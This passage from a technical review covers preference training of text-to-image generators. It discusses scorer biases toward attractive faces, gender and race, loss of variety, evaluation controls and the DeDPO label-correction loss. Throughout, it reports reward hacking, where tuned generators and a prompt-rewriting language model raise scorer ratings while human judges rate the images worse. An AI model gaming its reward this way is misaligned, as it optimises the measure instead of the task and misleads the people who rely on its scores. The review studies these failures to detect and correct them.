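| ReFL | 0.298 | 0.656 | 5.5% | 3.1% |
| DanceGRPO | 0.297 | 0.585 | 5.3% | 3.7% |

Both methods raised the scorer's ratings, but people found the images less realistic and worse overall. PickScore and ImageReward scores also rose, so checking with other common scorers would not have exposed the problem.

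Guo and colleagues tested a version of FLUX.1-dev that its developers had tuned with DanceGRPO on HPSv2.1 and CLIP. For about 64% of the rewritten prompts, the tuned version's image fit the prompt no better than its image from the ordinary caption did. It was also worse than FLUX.1-dev at showing negative emotions. In BLIP's ratings of how clearly each face showed the requested emotion, the tuned version scored 0.27 for anger, against 0.51 for FLUX.1-dev, and 0.36 for sadness, against 0.48. It scored higher for happiness, at 0.61 against 0.50.

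The effect was weaker when PickScore was the reward. Tuning Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on PickScore with Flow-GRPO made its images from the rewritten prompts more polished, raising their average HPSv3 score from 6.5 to 10.7. But there was no reliable drop in how often the judge rated those images a better match for the request than the ordinary ones.

Scorers can also favor particular subjects and styles. Liu and colleagues built a scorer on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium that rates images in the generator's compressed internal format, or latent space, without decoding them into pixels. When they used it for reinforcement learning, PickScore, which played no part in the training, rose along with the new scorer's ratings at first but later stalled or fell. By step 780, the generator was adding people nobody had asked for and drifting towards anime whenever the prompt didn't specify a realistic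 style. The team noticed that its scorer rated images with people higher, which is a trait bonus in the sense of the formula. They give examples of these changes but no counts, so the frequency is unknown. Penalties for moving away from the original generator delayed the changes.

Ma and colleagues, who developed HPSv3, tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 with DanceGRPO for 300 iterations on each of four scorers and reported less reward hacking with HPSv3 than with ImageReward, PickScore or HPSv2. Lim and Gandelsman, however, describe severe reward hacking with HPSv3. They kept the image generator frozen and trained a language model to rewrite its prompts during denoising. With HPSv3 as the reward, FLUX.1-dev's images beat those made with the default settings 67.5% of the time on HPSv3 but only 12.5% of the time according to Gemini, which also judged fit to the prompt. With Gemini's judgments as the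 reward, they won 57.5% of the time on HPSv3 and 60.3% according to Gemini.

Both accounts can be right, since HPSv3 may lead to fewer visible artifacts than older scorers and still reward attractive images that don't match the request. The image generator never changed in the second experiment, so the rewritten prompts must have caused the whole effect.

### What a fixed dataset prevents

In reinforcement learning, a generator can produce an odd image that the scorer overrates, then make more like it and drift further in the same direction. Stored pairs prevent this because the scorer rates only images that existed before training, so a generator that drifts towards purple gets no new reward for it. Pairs can rarely favor a purple cast if hardly any candidates have one. This may be why PickScore's labels led to muted colors in the inpainting experiment, while training directly against PickScore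 led to purple.

Ordinary candidates already vary in common traits such as brightness, so a dataset can favor bright images even if no single image is strange. Suppose a scorer rates brighter images higher, brightness accounts for a fifth of the variation in its ratings of the candidates for a prompt, and both brightness and ratings follow a bell curve. With two candidates, the preferred image would be brighter than the rejected one by 0.5 standard deviations on average. If a team instead pairs the highest-rated of 16 candidates with the lowest-rated, the average difference grows to 1.6 standard deviations.

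The Diffusion-DPO loss has no stopping point, so a consistent difference in color between preferred and rejected images can make the generator's output more colorful than any image in the dataset. The damage to preferred images that Fu and colleagues found also appears as a gradual drift towards saturated, distorted or low-fidelity pictures. This fault comes from the loss and could occur with human labels too, so oversaturated output doesn't prove that a scorer favored saturated images. Training on random or human labels with the same images and settings would help separate the effect of the loss from that of the scorer's preferences.

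### Loss of variety

Preference training can also make a generator's images more alike, even with a perfect scorer. In *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Jena, Taghibakhshi and colleagues (2024) prove that if training only maximizes the reward, the best solution is to always produce the single highest-scoring image for each prompt. The same follows from the formula for the best solution, where the factor $\exp(r/\beta)$ puts all the probability on the top image as beta approaches zero.

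After gradient training on PickScore, SDXL produced nearly the same picture for every random seed when given a prompt about an astronaut on a rainbow unicorn. The original generator had varied the pose and background. A penalty for drifting from the original generator helps, but the best penalty weight was 10 for SDXL and 0.1 for Stable Diffusion 1.4, which broke down at 10.

Diffusion-DPO penalizes departures from the reference model through beta, so its best solution still produces a range of images. Rewarding a trait can increase variety at first. When the share of images with the trait rises from 30% to 54%, the chance that two images for the same prompt differ in it rises from 42% to 50%. When the share reaches 90%, that chance falls to 18%. If most of the generator's images already have the trait, rewarding it reduces variety from the start.

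The measurements for fixed pairs are limited. In *Geometry-Aware Preference Optimization for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tracked how much a generator's images differed from one another in appearance and content during training. On both measures, standard Diffusion-DPO produced less varied images than their own method, and the gap widened as training went on. They attribute this to how the loss measures denoising errors, treating every direction of change alike, including those that lead away from natural-looking images. They compared two training methods, so their results don't show how much variety a scorer's labels remove compared with human labels. The brightness and color scores in *Follow-Your-Preference++* don't show this either, because they are averages, which can stay the same while the range of styles narrows.

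## How scorers' biases about people reach the generator

A scorer can overrate certain kinds of faces, just as it can overrate bright colors. This bias may begin with the raters and pass through their dataset into the scorer, then through the synthetic labels into the generator. Researchers have measured the bias in raters, datasets and scorers, and simple arithmetic gives its effect on the labels. Almost all the evidence on generators comes from methods that follow the scorer's gradient. None of the studies below tuned a generator on scorer-labelled pairs and then counted the kinds of people in its pictures.

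### Raters and their datasets

Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026), in *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, tested whether people mistake an attractive face for a good image. Their 47 participants each ranked 20 sets of four faces. They believed that a generator had made all the faces, but half were real photographs. The instructions asked them to rank the faces either by "image fidelity/quality" or by aesthetic preference. Participants then rated each face's attractiveness from 0 to 100.

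The team compared only the two photographs in each set to rule out differences between real and generated images. Participants tended to rank the face they found more attractive higher, whether they ranked by fidelity (p = 0.0018) or by aesthetic preference (p = 0.0006). The effect was stronger with the aesthetic wording (p = 0.028). Participants rated attractiveness after ranking the same faces, so some may have adjusted their ratings to match their earlier rankings.

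The team also used these rankings to simulate a leaderboard, where each side earns Elo points by winning comparisons. Attractive generated faces finished 124 points ahead of less attractive real ones, equivalent to winning 67% of comparisons. When the real faces were slightly more attractive, they led by 12 points. The team chose these match-ups to expose the weakness, so the figures don't measure how distorted existing leaderboards are.

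Cai, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *From Preferences to Prejudice*, looked for gender preferences in the data behind two scorers. They used pairs in which one image shows a man and the other a woman doing the same activity, such as cooking or reading. In HPDv2, the dataset behind HPSv2, raters preferred the images of men for 18 of 26 activities. In Pick-a-Pic, they preferred the images of women for 11 of 18. By chance alone, men would be preferred for at least 18 of 26 activities about 4% of the time, and women for at least 11 of 18 about 24% of the time, so the Pick-a-Pic result is very weak evidence.

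Cai and colleagues also report a strong preference for White people, who make up 43% of the HPDv2 total and 40% of the Pick-a-Pic total. But those shares may only reflect who appears in the images. They would show a preference if White people were more common in the preferred images than in the rejected ones.

### Attractiveness in the scorers

Mannering and colleagues tested which facial traits raise a scorer's rating by editing 40 attributes, one at a time, in 100 photographs. They made each edit at four strengths, producing 16,000 images, and had every scorer rate each image against the caption "a photo of a face". The table shows, for each scorer, the attribute whose edit strength correlated most strongly with its ratings.

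| Scorer | Strongest correlate | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| HPSv2.1 | Attractive | 0.68 |
| PickScore | Attractive | 0.64 |
| HPSv3 | Attractive | 0.52 |
| MPS | Attractive | 0.49 |
| ImageReward | Narrow eyes | −0.39 |
| LAION aesthetic predictor | Blond hair | 0.37 |
| CLIP | Heavy makeup | −0.33 |

Attractiveness ranked fourth for ImageReward, with a correlation of 0.30, and was outside the top five for CLIP and the aesthetic predictor. PickScore, MPS and HPSv2.1 started as CLIP models, so preference training probably introduced the bias. ImageReward's annotators were told to judge fit to the prompt, fidelity and harmlessness, which may explain its weaker bias. When a language model wrote a separate caption for each image, ImageReward's link with attractiveness disappeared. For the other preference scorers, the link usually weakened but remained.

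An edit meant to make a face more attractive can also change its apparent age or gender, or the quality of the image. Unedited photographs avoid that problem, and on two collections of them, HPSv3's scores correlated at 0.35 with people's attractiveness labels. Attractiveness would account for about 12% of the variation in those scores, which is enough to decide many close pairs.

### Gender and race in the scorers

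*Bias at the End of the Score* (Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested five scorers on sets of matched images that differ mainly in the perceived race or gender of the person. The scorers were PickScore, ImageReward, HPSv2 (called HPS in the paper), VQAScore and CLIP. The prompts described the person with an adjective, such as "friendly" or "dishonest", or with an occupation. The team used regression to estimate how much of each score difference was associated with race, gender or their combination.

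Prompts naming occupations produced the largest gender gaps in scores. On one set of matched faces, such prompts made up an average of 27 of the 30 with the biggest gaps. The gaps followed US labor statistics, with men scoring higher for occupations that employ mostly men and women for those that employ mostly women. The exceptions favored men, who also scored higher for a substantial number of mostly female occupations. Gender mattered less when the image showed a uniform or a workplace, presumably because these gave the scorer other evidence of the occupation.

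CLIP had no preference training, so some of this stereotyping probably comes from web captions. If most captioned pictures of nurses show women, CLIP will score a picture of a male nurse as a poorer match for the word. When labeling a preference dataset, a scorer with this bias would tend to rank a picture of a woman above one of a man for "a photo of a nurse", though the prompt doesn't mention gender.

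HPSv2 and ImageReward ranked images of White people highest and images of Asian people lowest, even when the prompt was an insult. VQAScore ranked images of White people higher than those of Black people for positive prompts and lower for negative ones. In these images, earrings, facial hair or the background sometimes change along with race or gender. These differences could explain individual gaps, but they are less likely to explain a pattern that recurs across several image sets.

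Cai and colleagues got a different result on race. They had FLUX generate 100 images for each combination of activity, ethnicity and gender, then scored them against prompts that left out the trait being tested. Images of White people scored below the average for the seven ethnic groups on HPSv2 and HPSv2.1, and lowest of all on HPSv2. The two studies used different images and prompts, so how a scorer ranks racial groups on one set of images does not reliably predict how it will rank them on another.

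On average, HPSv2 scored men 0.60 standard deviations higher than women, whereas CLIP scored them 0.07 lower. PickScore and HPSv2.1 favored women by 0.12 and 0.10, but neither differed significantly from CLIP. Two versions of the same scorer can therefore have quite different gender biases.

### From scores to labels

These score gaps imply rough label rates if the scores for men and women follow bell curves with the same spread. HPSv2 rates men 0.60 standard deviations higher, so in pairs that show one man and one woman, it would label the man as preferred about 66% of the time. PickScore would label the woman as preferred about 53% of the time.

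As with brightness, pairing the best candidate with the worst makes the skew much larger. In a pool of eight images of men and eight of women, HPSv2 would rank an image of a man first about three quarters of the time and an image of a woman last equally often. Among the resulting pairs with one man and one woman, the image of the man would be preferred about nine times in ten.

An ensemble may reduce the gender bias, because HPSv2 and PickScore are biased in opposite directions. It is less likely to remove the bias towards attractive faces, which most of the preference scorers share, including three of the five used for Syn-Pic.

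### Optimizing the starting noise

Abdel Magid's and Mannering's teams both used ReNO, which repeatedly adjusts an image's starting noise to raise the score and leaves the generator's weights unchanged.

Abdel Magid and colleagues first used prompts such as "full body photo of a female eating a pizza" with three fast generators. Before and after optimization, a classifier flagged images with any sexual or otherwise unsafe content, including those in its mildest category. Optimizing for PickScore increased the share of flagged images by 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men, averaged over the generators. Exposed skin, as a share of the visible person, also rose 2.3 times as much for women as for men.

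The team acknowledges that the classifier may flag some bodies more readily than others, but the separate measure of skin shows the same pattern. PickScore may have learned this tendency from its training data. *Ranking-based Preference Optimization for Diffusion Models from Implicit User Feedback* (2025) notes that Pick-a-Pic v2 contains sexual and violent prompts from its users, who would naturally have chosen the images that matched those prompts.

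In a second experiment, Abdel Magid's team tested whether optimization changes a person's apparent race. For 15 occupations, the team searched for starting noise that made a neutral prompt, such as "photo of a doctor", produce a person of a particular race and gender. It then optimized that noise for each scorer. Optimizing for HPSv2 turned 89.2% of the images of non-White people into images of White people, compared with 76.1% for ImageReward and 36.2% for CLIP. Images of White people nearly always stayed that way. Optimizing for ImageReward also turned more than 39% of the women into men.

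These percentages probably overstate the scorers' influence. The generators rarely produce such varied people from a neutral prompt, so the team had to search for noise that would. Almost any disturbance could then push the image back towards the generator's usual output. When the team ran the optimization in reverse, lowering the score, non-White people mostly stayed non-White, so the scorers do seem to have contributed. But the test can't separate their effect from the generator's own tendencies. It also can't rank the scorers fairly, because the method gives each one a different weight.

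The race labels add more uncertainty. The team assigned them by comparing each image's CLIP vector with averages for real people who had reported their own race and gender, but a change in lighting or polish could also move that vector. The fast generators may be unusual too. *DefaultShift* (2026) found that one of them, Turbo, differed from its slower reference generator in the perceived gender and skin tone of people in 32 occupations, even though no scorer was involved.

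Mannering and colleagues optimized for HPSv2.1 with the prompt "a photo of an unattractive face". In 20 steps, the predicted attractiveness of faces from PixArt-α, an open generator, rose from 0.15 to 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1. HPSv2.1 received the same prompt, so its bias toward attractive faces outweighed the explicit request. In a further test on 300 images, 61 faces changed from male to female and only three from female to male. Nearly all the faces that changed age group became younger. A classifier labelled every face White before and after, so this test provides no evidence about race.

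### Tuning the generator with the scorer's gradient

Changing a generator's weights is closer to what happens in preference training. Mannering and colleagues used gradient methods to tune Stable Diffusion 1.5 on HPSv2.1 and a small face generator on PickScore. In both, predicted attractiveness trended upwards over three rounds of training. The faces tuned on PickScore also became younger and more often female, and non-White faces commonly became White.

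Cai and colleagues traced how bias passes from the scorer to a video generator. They used consistency distillation, training a fast student generator to imitate a slower teacher, while also training the student to raise an image scorer's rating of its frames. This stage used no preference pairs, so human choices affected the student only through the scorers.

The team then generated videos from prompts that don't specify gender, such as "An East Asian person is baking cookies", and had three vision-language models classify the person. The table gives the percentage of videos showing men, converted from the reported gender scores. The last two rows come from scorers the team built to prefer one gender.

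| Scorer used in training | Scorer's lean towards men, in standard deviations | Videos showing men |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 90% |
| HPSv2 | +0.60 | 96% |
| HPSv2.1 | −0.10 | 61% |
| PickScore | −0.12 | 69% |
| Built to prefer men | +1.53 | 98% |
| Built to prefer women | −0.74 | 65% |

The two purpose-built scorers provide the clearest causal evidence. Cai and colleagues trained both on the same 2.94 million pairs, each showing a man and a woman of the same ethnicity doing the same thing. For one scorer they marked every man as preferred, and for the other every woman. Reversing the labels alone changed the share of men in the final videos from 98% to 65%. A rule assigned these labels, so they were far more one-sided than those in any ordinary dataset.

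Each scorer shifts the generator in the direction of its own bias, but a larger bias doesn't always produce a larger shift. HPSv2.1 favoured women by only 0.10 standard deviations, yet it reduced the share of men in generated images more than a scorer with a bias of 0.74 did. This is probably because gender is correlated with other traits that these scorers reward, such as youth or attractiveness.

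Other rewards can also reverse the effect. T2V-Turbo, a released video generator, used HPSv2.1 and two video-text models as rewards, and it showed men slightly more often than its base generator did (92% against 88%).

Tuning changed the racial mix of the videos much less than the gender mix. When the prompt mentioned only "a person", White people appeared in 89% of the original generator's classifiable videos, compared with 87% after tuning with HPSv2, 93% with HPSv2.1 and 88% with PickScore. These shares are converted from Cai and colleagues' scores, which compare each group's share with an equal split among only the groups that appeared. The number of groups varied between generators, so the original scores aren't comparable, and they make HPSv2.1 seem to improve racial balance even though the share of White people rose.

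On 400 videos, the classifiers matched the majority of three human annotators 99.0% of the time for gender and 83.3% for ethnicity. The only gender options were "man" and "woman", and all the categories describe how a generated person looks.

### What carries over to preference pairs

As with color, a scorer's bias about people can enter a fixed dataset only where the candidates differ in the relevant trait. If 90% of the people a generator produces are men, only 18% of two-candidate pairs will show one man and one woman. With 16 candidates, 81% of prompts will have at least one image of a woman, and a scorer with a strong gender bias will often rank that image first or last.

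If a prompt specifies a woman, gender can't affect the preference label, but her age, clothes and attractiveness still vary from seed to seed. The bias towards attractive faces is therefore the most likely to pass through preference pairs, because attractiveness varies in nearly every set of portraits. Large changes in race or sexual content are less certain to carry over from noise optimization, which can create images unlike any of the stored candidates used to make pairs.

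Pair training may influence who appears in an image more directly than the method Mannering's team used, even if it is gentler in other respects. Jena and colleagues found that the early, noisy steps of denoising determine which of several possible pictures emerges, and the later steps add detail. Mannering's team passed PickScore's gradient through only the last step, while Diffusion-DPO also trains on noisy steps.

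The available measurements of pair-trained generators cover only sexual content, and the training pairs were labeled by people, not by a reward model. *Aligning Diffusion Models by Optimizing Human Utility* (2024) ran a safety classifier on images from Stable Diffusion 1.5 before and after Diffusion-DPO training on Pick-a-Pic v2. The share of flagged images rose from 4.4% to 5.8% on Pick-a-Pic prompts and from 1.0% to 1.3% on the safer HPSv2 prompts. These increases are far smaller than the 19-point increase from optimizing noise for PickScore, although the prompts and classifiers differ. Training on PickScore's labels might have a larger or smaller effect than training on the users' own.

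Neutral prompts can also produce this content. *Automated Filtering of Human Feedback Data for Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* tested DPO-trained generators on prompts including "a woman standing" and reported that training on all of Pick-a-Pic v2 can lead to extremely harmful images. The test compared training on the full dataset with training on filtered data, so it doesn't show how much harmful content preference training added to what the original generator already produced. Synthetic datasets that reuse Pick-a-Pic's prompts, such as Syn-Pic, may inherit some of this material unless their developers filter it out.

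Any test of which people a tuned generator depicts also needs the untuned generator as a baseline. *Training-Free Debiasing of Diffusion Models via CLIP-Guided Denoising Optimization* (2026) found clear gender and racial imbalances in Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1 for prompts such as "doctor", "nurse" and "CEO", before any preference training. Cai's original video generator showed mostly men for the tested activities, although its video training data showed slightly more women than men. Cai and colleagues suspect that the skew came from the image generator on which the video generator was built.

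An unbiased scorer wouldn't necessarily correct such a skew, because labels that favor neither men nor women don't push the generator to change their proportion. *Preference Optimization with Multi-Sample Comparisons* (2024) addresses the gender and race mix of Stable Diffusion 1.5 by extending DPO from single images to groups of images. This lets the labels favor a balanced group of pictures of doctors, which an ordinary preference pair can't do because it compares only two pictures.

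## Testing the tuned model and correcting the labels

Tuning on PickScore's labels teaches a generator to make images that PickScore scores highly. A higher PickScore after tuning shows that the training worked, but the score would rise whether the generator had learned to draw better hands or only to mute its colors. This check is most useful when the score doesn't rise, because that points to weak labels or poor settings.

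A gain on a second scorer is somewhat stronger evidence, since it can't come from quirks that only the first scorer has, but it could still come from quirks they share. Mannering and colleagues give an example, though it is only one pair of images. They had Stable Diffusion 1.5 make an attractive face, blurred it, and had the much newer GPT-Image-2 restore it as an unattractive one. With the neutral prompt "a photo of a face", ImageReward, PickScore, HPSv2.1 and MPS all scored the older generator's face higher, despite its misshapen irises and unnatural teeth.

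### Scorers left out of training

A held-out scorer should differ from the training scorer in its data, its backbone and preferably its task. *Manifold Drift in Flow Preference Optimization* (2026) builds its preference data with text-recognition software and tests the results with GenEval, HPSv3 and a third scorer, none of which measures the same thing as the training reward. Changing only the backbone also helps a little. *DiT-Reward* (2026) introduces a scorer trained on the same data as HPSv3 but built on a diffusion model, and reports that the two scorers push a generator towards different biases. But both were trained on ratings from the same people, so both can pick up any taste those raters share.

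In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) show that tuning can improve a model on some measures while making it worse on others. They tuned Janus-Pro, which generates images piece by piece instead of by denoising, on one reward at a time. With HPS as the reward, HPS and aesthetic scores rose but measures of object correctness fell. With an object detector as the reward, the opposite happened. Every reward they tried also led to structural flaws, such as duplicated limbs, so they tested whether common scorers penalise such flaws. They recorded which image scored higher in each of 202 pairs of one clean and one flawed image.

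| Scorer | Clean image higher | Tie | Flawed image higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAION aesthetic predictor | 84 | 0 | 118 |
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 |

HPS did little better than chance, and the aesthetic predictor did worse. A held-out test that relies on these two models could miss that a generator had started to draw extra arms.

A higher guidance scale can also raise reward scores without improving the images. For one prompt, *Guidance Matters* (2026) reports that raising SDXL's guidance scale from 5.5 to 20 lifted its HPSv2 score from 31.5 to 32.6, even as the images began to degrade. Scores from most other common scorers also rose over that range, though those from PickScore and the aesthetic predictor did not. A team should therefore test the tuned generator and the original at the same scale, then run the original at a few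 higher ones. If the original can match the tuned generator's scores at a higher scale, the training may have achieved little that a user couldn't get by changing that setting.

### Prompt checks, people and judges

Object-level checks such as GenEval cover what appeal-based scorers measure poorly, but they need updating. *EPIC* (2026), which introduces a method for controlling generation, reports that GPT-5.5 reviewed 227 of its images that GenEval had marked as failures and judged 190 of them correct. The review covered only images marked as failures, so it doesn't show how many incorrect images GenEval had passed. GenEval relies on an object detector that is several years old, and GenEval 2 is a better choice for strong generators.

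Generating only one image per prompt also makes benchmark scores noisy. *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* (2026) estimates that a score based on single images had a standard error of 1.3 points for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and 2.4 points for FLUX.2-klein. Averaging four images per prompt halved both. Many of the differences between scorers or losses are smaller than these standard errors.

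People should compare the images in random order, without knowing which generator made them, and should judge looks and fit to the prompt separately. *Manifold Drift in Flow Preference Optimization* used separate questions, but its annotator was one of the paper's authors, so the result is hard to rely on. The test also needs many comparisons, because a win rate of 54% is only two standard errors above chance after 625 of them.

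Papers also differ in how they count ties. In the user study for the first version of *Follow-Your-Preference++*, volunteers preferred the tuned FLUX.1 Fill to the original 45% of the time and called a tie 40% of the time. The win rate is 75% if ties are left out and 65% if each counts as half a win.

Vision-language models are cheaper judges, and they work best on specific questions. In *UniGenBench++* (2025), Gemini matched the human consensus on 86% of 1,200 judgments about whether an image met a stated requirement, while a single annotator matched the consensus of the others 95% of the time. When a model compares two images, their order can affect its answer, so Lim and Gandelsman ask twice with the order reversed and count conflicting answers as a tie.

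Human raters and judge models both have biases of taste. If raters mistake an attractive face for a better image, a blind comparison will favor a generator that makes everyone more attractive, and a judge model may have learned the same preference. A high win rate can then result from the bias that the team is looking for. Asking raters about fidelity reduces this bias but doesn't remove it, so the team also has to count how often the trait appears in the generated images.

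### Controls and trait counts

A random-label control keeps the same pairs and settings but replaces every label with a random one. Any gain that also appears in this run can't come from the scorer's labels. *Follow-Your-Preference++* instead drew random pairs from the candidates, so its control changed the training images as well as the labels.

Images can become oversaturated when training keeps widening the margin, and training on random labels won't reproduce this effect. Human labels on the same pairs are a better control for it.

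To count traits, the team writes a fixed list of prompts that don't mention the trait, such as "a person reading" or "a street in the afternoon". It generates images from these prompts with the same seeds before and after tuning, then counts how many show the trait. Software can measure brightness and saturation directly from the pixels. For styles, *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* has a vision-language model answer four yes/no questions about unrequested styles for every test image. Faces need a classifier, which also makes errors. The attractiveness predictor used by Mannering and colleagues matched the labels on held-out photographs only 81% of the time.

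Using the same seeds makes the test much more sensitive. Suppose 150 of 500 images are bright before tuning and 180 after. With different seeds, that difference would be about two standard errors. With the same seeds, the team can see which images changed. If 50 became bright and 20 stopped being bright, the difference is 3.6 standard errors. The list should contain many different prompts, because images made for the same prompt tend to resemble each other.

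A second list should contain prompts for the opposite of the suspected bias, such as a dim room, muted colors or a plain face. These prompts test whether a user can still override the generator's default behavior, which the neutral prompts show.

| Symptom | Likely causes | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| Scores rise while human preference falls | Reward hacking | Test earlier checkpoints and look at the images whose scores rose most |
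| All images grow brighter | The scorer's taste, or a margin that keeps widening | Compare the brightness of preferred and rejected images, then train on human labels for the same pairs |
| Requested plainness is ignored | The scorer puts appeal above the prompt | Score plain and polished images against prompts that ask for plainness |
| People or anime styles appear unasked | A bonus for that subject or style | Count them on neutral prompts before and after tuning |
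| Random labels do almost as well | Noise, or a side effect of training | Repeat both runs with new training seeds |
| GenEval falls but people see no mistakes | An outdated detector | Have people review a sample of passes and failures |

### The DeDPO loss

When these tests reveal a bias in the labels, a team can correct it with a small number of human votes. Pham and colleagues developed a loss for this, debiased DPO (DeDPO).

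It starts by treating Diffusion-DPO as a yes/no prediction. For two images $x^0$ and $x^1$, let $z = 1$ if a person prefers $x^1$ and $z = 0$ if the person prefers $x^0$. Let $g$ be the probability that the generator implicitly assigns to $x^1$ being the preferred image, which is the sigmoid of its margin $m$ towards $x^1$. The loss on the pair is

$$\ell(g, z) = -z\log g - (1-z)\log(1-g)$$

Now suppose that all $n$ pairs have a synthetic label $\hat z$, but only $n_l$ of them also have a human label. The obvious approach is to use human labels where they exist and synthetic ones elsewhere, but this trains the generator largely on the labeller's taste. DeDPO uses the synthetic labels on every pair and then adds a correction:

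$$L_{\text{DeDPO}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{all pairs}} \ell(g, \hat z) + \frac{1}{n_l}\sum_{\text{human-labelled}} \big[\ell(g, z) - \ell(g, \hat z)\big]$$

The second sum measures how much the loss changes when a human label replaces the synthetic one. If the team chose the human-labelled pairs at random, the average of $\ell(g, \hat z)$ over those pairs has the same expected value as its average over all pairs. The two cancel:

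$$\mathbb{E}[L_{\text{DeDPO}}] = \mathbb{E}[\ell(g, \hat z)] + \mathbb{E}[\ell(g, z)] - \mathbb{E}[\ell(g, \hat z)] = \mathbb{E}[\ell(g, z)]$$

This leaves the expected loss with human labels on every pair. The result holds however bad the synthetic labels are, because their errors are added once and subtracted once.

The loss is linear in the label, so the terms for each human-labelled pair combine into one loss with a new target:

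$$\hat w = \hat z + \frac{n}{n_l}(z - \hat z)$$

Pairs without a human label keep $\hat z$ as their target. When 25% of the pairs have human labels, $n/n_l$ is 4, so the loss corrects each wrong synthetic label with a weight of 4. The last column of the table gives $\hat w - 0.5$, the push towards $x^1$ at the start of training.

| Pair | Synthetic label | Human label | Target | Push towards $x^1$ |
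|---|---|---|---|---|
| No human label | 0 | – | 0 | −0.5 |
| Labeller right | 1 | 1 | 1 | +0.5 |
| Labeller wrong | 0 | 1 | 4 | +3.5 |
| Labeller wrong | 1 | 0 | −3 | −3.5 |

Suppose 1,000 pairs each compare a photograph with a glossy illustration. Everyone prefers the photograph, the labeller always picks the illustration, and people have judged 250 of the pairs. Each label normally pushes the model half a unit towards the image it favours. Mixing the labels gives 750 wrong ones and 250 right ones, so the net push is 250 units towards illustrations. With DeDPO, the 750 unjudged pairs push 375 units towards illustrations, but the 250 corrected pairs push 875 units towards photographs. The net push is 500 units towards photographs, the same as 1,000 human labels would give.

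DeDPO can also restore people's disagreement to the training targets. If people's votes on such pairs split 70 to 30, the targets average 0.7 whichever image the labeller picks. The best margin across similar pairs is then finite again, at 0.85.

The problem is worse, however, for a single corrected pair. With a target of 4, the slope of the loss stays between −4 and −3 however wide the margin grows, whereas with an ordinary label it shrinks towards zero. A generator that memorised a few corrected pairs could therefore drive the loss far below zero without learning anything general. Pham and colleagues avoid this case in their convergence proof by assuming that the margins have a limit.

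The team can sample pairs for human labelling unevenly, as long as it knows each pair's chance of selection and weights the pair by the inverse of that chance. A team worried about portraits could have people judge half of the portrait pairs and a tenth of the rest, with weights of 2 and 10. But if it sends people only the close calls, the other pairs have no chance of selection, and weighting can't correct for their absence.

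### What DeDPO achieved

Pham and colleagues tested DeDPO on the same two sets of 5,000 pairs used for the simple mixture. Each set had 1,250 human labels and 3,750 from Qwen2.5-VL. They filled half of each training batch with human-labelled pairs, which lowers the correction weight from 4 to 2 but doesn't change the expected loss. The table gives average HPSv3 scores on PartiPrompts.

| Pairs and generator | 1,250 human labels only | Simple mixture | DeDPO | 5,000 human labels |
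|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick-a-Pic, Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 4.99 | 5.07 | 5.19 | 5.15 |
| Pick-a-Pic, SDXL | 6.53 | 6.71 | 6.99 | 7.01 |
| HPDv2, Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 4.75 | 4.76 | 4.79 | 4.79 |
| HPDv2, SDXL | 6.28 | 6.38 | 6.46 | 6.49 |

DeDPO came close to the results of full human labelling with a quarter of the human labels. It gained more over the mixture on Pick-a-Pic, where Qwen2.5-VL's labels matched human labels less often (on about 83% of pairs, against 93% on HPDv2), so there were more errors to correct. On HPDv2, the gains were at most about as large as the variation between random seeds.

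The PickScore results should be read with more caution, because the team had also used PickScore to select the pairs. On the selected pairs, DeDPO raised Stable Diffusion 1.5's PickScore by 0.20 over the mixture. On a random 5,000 pairs from Pick-a-Pic, the gain fell to 0.06. ImageReward, which was not used to select pairs, still ranked DeDPO above the mixture on the random pairs. Among images from four tuned versions of the generator, it placed DeDPO's first for 29% of prompts and the mixture's first for 23%.

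In the blind human comparison, raters preferred DeDPO to the mixture 57.3% of the time on visual quality and 54.1% overall. They preferred it 53.4% of the time on prompt following, a difference that chance could explain, and about half of those comparisons were ties. Raters preferred the model trained with full human labelling to DeDPO 54.0% of the time overall (95% confidence interval 50.1% to 57.9%), so the extra human labels probably still helped.

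The team also varied the labeller. DeDPO helped most when the labels came from models or were deliberately biased towards animated images over photorealistic ones, which is the kind of error it was designed for. It was less effective with random labels. When coin flips supplied the 3,750 synthetic labels, DeDPO reached a PickScore of 21.65, better than the mixture's 21.56 but below the 21.76 from the 1,250 human labels alone. The loss is still right on average, but random labels add noise.

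With the human labels fixed at 1,250, DeDPO improved slightly as the synthetic pool grew to 38,800 pairs but got worse at 98,800. The added pairs ranked lower on PickScore, and models trained entirely on human labels also got worse as the team added these pairs, so pair quality was probably part of the problem.

### Why the correction needs fresh votes

These labellers were general vision-language models, CLIP, and, in one test, the generator itself. None was a preference scorer like PickScore or HPSv2. The algebra would also work for PickScore, but only if PickScore had not been trained on the votes used to correct it.

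A labeller that has memorised the 250 human-labelled pairs in a set of 1,000 agrees with every human label, so the correction is zero. If it is wrong on 30% of the other 750 pairs, all 225 wrong labels remain. The proof fails because the labeller's loss on the human-labelled pairs no longer represents its loss on the rest. Pham and colleagues call this double-dipping. When the generator labelled pairs after training on the same human votes, DeDPO raised its PickScore by only 0.05 over the mixture, compared with 0.20 when Qwen2.5-VL was the labeller.

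A team that labelled Syn-Pic with PickScore therefore couldn't correct the labels with old votes from Pick-a-Pic. PickScore was trained on those votes, and the Pick-a-Pic pairs aren't a random sample of Syn-Pic because they show different images. The team would need new votes on its own pairs, and 1,250 of them would cost $62.50 at five cents each. But Syn-Pic has about 348,000 pairs, so the correction weight would be 278. Filling half of each batch with human-labelled pairs would lower the weight to 2. Training would then use each of those pairs about 277 times as often as any other, which makes the generator more likely to memorise them.

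A small sample can also miss rare biases. If a labeller misjudges one kind of image that appears in 1% of the pairs, 1,250 random votes will include about 12 examples of it, and 100 votes about one.

### Adjusting the scores

DeDPO steers the generator towards what human raters choose, so it would also pass on their preference for attractive faces. Mannering and colleagues try to remove that preference from the scores. They take a scorer's rating $S$ and a predicted attractiveness $A$ for each face, and compute an adjusted score:

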